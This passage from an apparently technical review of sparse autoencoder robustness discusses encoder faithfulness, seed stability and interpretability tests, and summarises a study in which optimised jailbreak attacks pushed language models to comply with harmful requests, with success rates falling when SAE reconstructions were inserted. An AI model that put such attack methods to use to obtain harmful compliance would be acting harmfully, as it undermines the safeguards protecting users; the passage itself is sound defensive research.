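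O'Neill and colleagues reply in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that this restriction is too strict, because many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation produce the activations. They also cite their two-layer encoder's higher interpretability scores. Neither argument fully answers the concern. The first is about how the model produced the activation, while Bricken and colleagues worried about what the model can extract from it afterwards. The scores measure whether a description predicts when a latent is active, and a description can do this even if the model never uses the concept it describes.

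A better reply is that most SAEs are applied to a layer with several more after it, and those later layers could remove one concept's interference before reading another. How much decoding power is realistic would then depend on how many layers remain. Bricken and colleagues' concern was especially strong for the model they studied, which had a single layer and almost nothing after the activations.

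A simple encoder doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Olah trained a one-layer transcoder to imitate a small network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a latent for that input, although the network treats it like any other. The latent made the code sparser without making the output less accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a similar problem in a toy model, where transcoders that span several layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps. Even with a restricted encoder, researchers therefore still need to test whether the model uses the latents.

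### What the SAE leaves out

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, provides evidence that the part of an activation an SAE discards can affect behaviour. They took six language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and replaced the activations at one layer with an existing SAE's reconstructions. They then optimized attacks to make the models comply with harmful requests, separately for the models with and without the SAE. Using the SAE reduced the median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05% for one attack and from 19.35% to 9.7% for another. One figure caption describes the attacks as made for the unmodified models, but the results for individual models fit separately optimized attacks better.

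The success rates changed, so the reconstructions did not preserve everything that mattered to the attacks. Explaining a successful attack using only the latents could therefore miss part of what made it work.

Sparser codes reduced attack success more. In Gemma 2 9B, attacks made for the unmodified model succeeded 77.3% of the time without an SAE, 21.2% with an SAE at an L0 of 310, and 0.9% at an L0 of 11. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend, but its success rates of 0.5% and 2.3% represent only one and five of about 218 requests.

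It is unclear how much normal performance the models lost. Saiyed and colleagues say that SAEs in early layers block the most attacks but may disturb the model. However, they judged the disturbance by how often the model complied with harmful requests when nobody attacked it, and they report no test of ordinary abilities. The loss could be large, as it was when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4.

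General damage to the model could explain part of the result. Even without an attack, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 30.9% to 16.0% with an SAE, perhaps because a damaged model gives fewer useful answers of any kind. The second attack provides little evidence of any other effect, because its average success rate also fell by about half and was lower than the no-attack rate even on the unmodified models. The first attack is more informative because it raised the rate by 28.5 percentage points on the unmodified models but by only 7.2 points on the models with an SAE.

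The SAE may also have made the search for an attack harder without removing the vulnerability. Saiyed and colleagues argue against this explanation, known as gradient masking, because gradients can pass through the SAE, but those gradients can still guide the search poorly. Their shorter search had evidently not reached its full strength, because running it three times as long against Llama with an SAE produced attacks that succeeded on the unmodified Llama 64% of the time instead of 24%.

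The size of the effect also depends on how the answers are judged. In a separate test with ready-made attack prompts, the average attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier. According to another, it fell from 44.8% to 41.4%, which is within the margin of error, and a search for refusal phrases showed no improvement. Saiyed and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random errors of the same size as the SAE's, so we can't tell whether the effect depends on what the SAE discards or only on how much.

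### Blurred and missing concepts

Some methods for making codes robust may make their latents harder to interpret. The elastic net tends to activate overlapping latents together, so if the latents for "refund" and "complaint" have similar columns, both may activate whenever either concept is present. An attacker who replaces one concept with the other then changes the code very little, but for the same reason a reader can't tell from the code which concept is present.

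Higher thresholds remove weak activity, which may include concepts that the model uses. There is no direct evidence on how often this happens, but *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) tested 20 SAEs of four types and found that, in three types, rarely active latents were more likely to influence the model's output. In those three types, which include ReLU and gated SAEs, the rank correlations between how often latents were active and whether they influenced the output were between −0.70 and −0.10. TopK SAEs showed the opposite, with a correlation of 0.74, which the paper attributes to a side effect of the TopK rule on its measure of influence. A rare latent can still be strong when it is active, so a higher threshold won't necessarily silence it. After raising thresholds, it would help to check which latents fall silent and whether the model's output depended on them.

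### Robustness to inputs and stability across seeds

Researchers also call an SAE stable if a second training run with a different random seed produces the same latents. This property is separate from robustness to inputs. An attacker can switch the latents of a published SAE whether or not another seed would have produced the same ones. Conversely, two runs might produce different pairs of axes for the same plane of activation space. The latents from each run could have wide margins even though they represent different concepts.

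In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how stable latents were across seeds in GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had a column whose cosine similarity to the latent's own column was at least 0.7. In the table, unstable latents recurred in at most 5% of the other runs and stable ones in at least 95%.

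| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were much more stable than TopK SAEs but explained less of the variance. This trade-off between stability and variance explained isn't fixed, because JumpReLU matched the best TopK result with about a third as many unstable latents, although it used slightly more latents per input. In the main TopK setting, training for longer reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8%.

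Individual unstable latents seldom recurred, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 concepts lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 concepts reliably but divided up the plane differently from run to run. In GPT-2, switching off unstable latents affected the model's predictions much less than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were switched off. A developer who wants robust latents could therefore start with the stable ones.

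Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAEs*, found worse agreement between training runs in image models. Even with the best pairing of dictionary columns from two runs, the average cosine similarity for popular SAEs was often only 0.4 to 0.5. Their remedy requires each column to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of the centres of activation clusters. A relaxed version, which lets columns deviate slightly from these averages, reconstructed activations about as well as a TopK SAE, and its dictionaries agreed much better across runs. However, the method constrains only the dictionary and not the encoder, so an attacker may still be able to switch latents on and off easily.

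### Tests for a robust latent

A robust SAE should pass the same interpretability tests as an ordinary SAE with the same L0, on both ordinary and attacked text. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing a latent's description on unseen examples of the concept and on near misses, which resemble those examples but lack the concept. An attack can supply difficult cases of both kinds if a person judges whether the concept is still present.

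A high score for latents' descriptions isn't enough to establish that the latents describe the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights can also score highly, although few of their latents recur across seeds. Robust training should therefore preserve the difference in stability across seeds between SAEs for the trained model and SAEs for a random one.

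Testers should also check that each latent still activates for its feature. In a test on known features, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found a latent whose dictionary column matched its feature with a cosine similarity of 0.92 but which never activated for it, so switching the latent off changed nothing. Robust training that freezes the dictionary and changes only the encoder could easily cause the same problem, and the columns would still match as well as before. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) offers a quick check that needs no text, which estimates the tokens that activate a latent by comparing its encoder row with the model's token embeddings. If these tokens differ before and after robust training, the latent probably needs a new label.

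The next question is whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would also remove the SAE's error, which may have effects of its own, as the experiment by Saiyed and colleagues suggests. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

The size of an edit's effect needs to be measured directly, because *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that scores linking latents to a behaviour don't indicate how much editing those latents will change it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes checking whether an edit has similar effects in different contexts. For a robust SAE, those contexts should include attacked texts.

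Editing latents can't reveal every case where an attack has misled the model. In the weapons example, the accurate code already has the weapons latent at zero, so switching it off does nothing. A tester can instead subtract the activation's component along the weapons direction, which lowers the neuron's reading from 0.6 to zero. If the model then stops refusing, it had acted on a concept that wasn't in the text. This test can also mislead, because Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. Testers should therefore keep edited values within the range that occurs naturally and compare their edits with edits of the same size in other directions.
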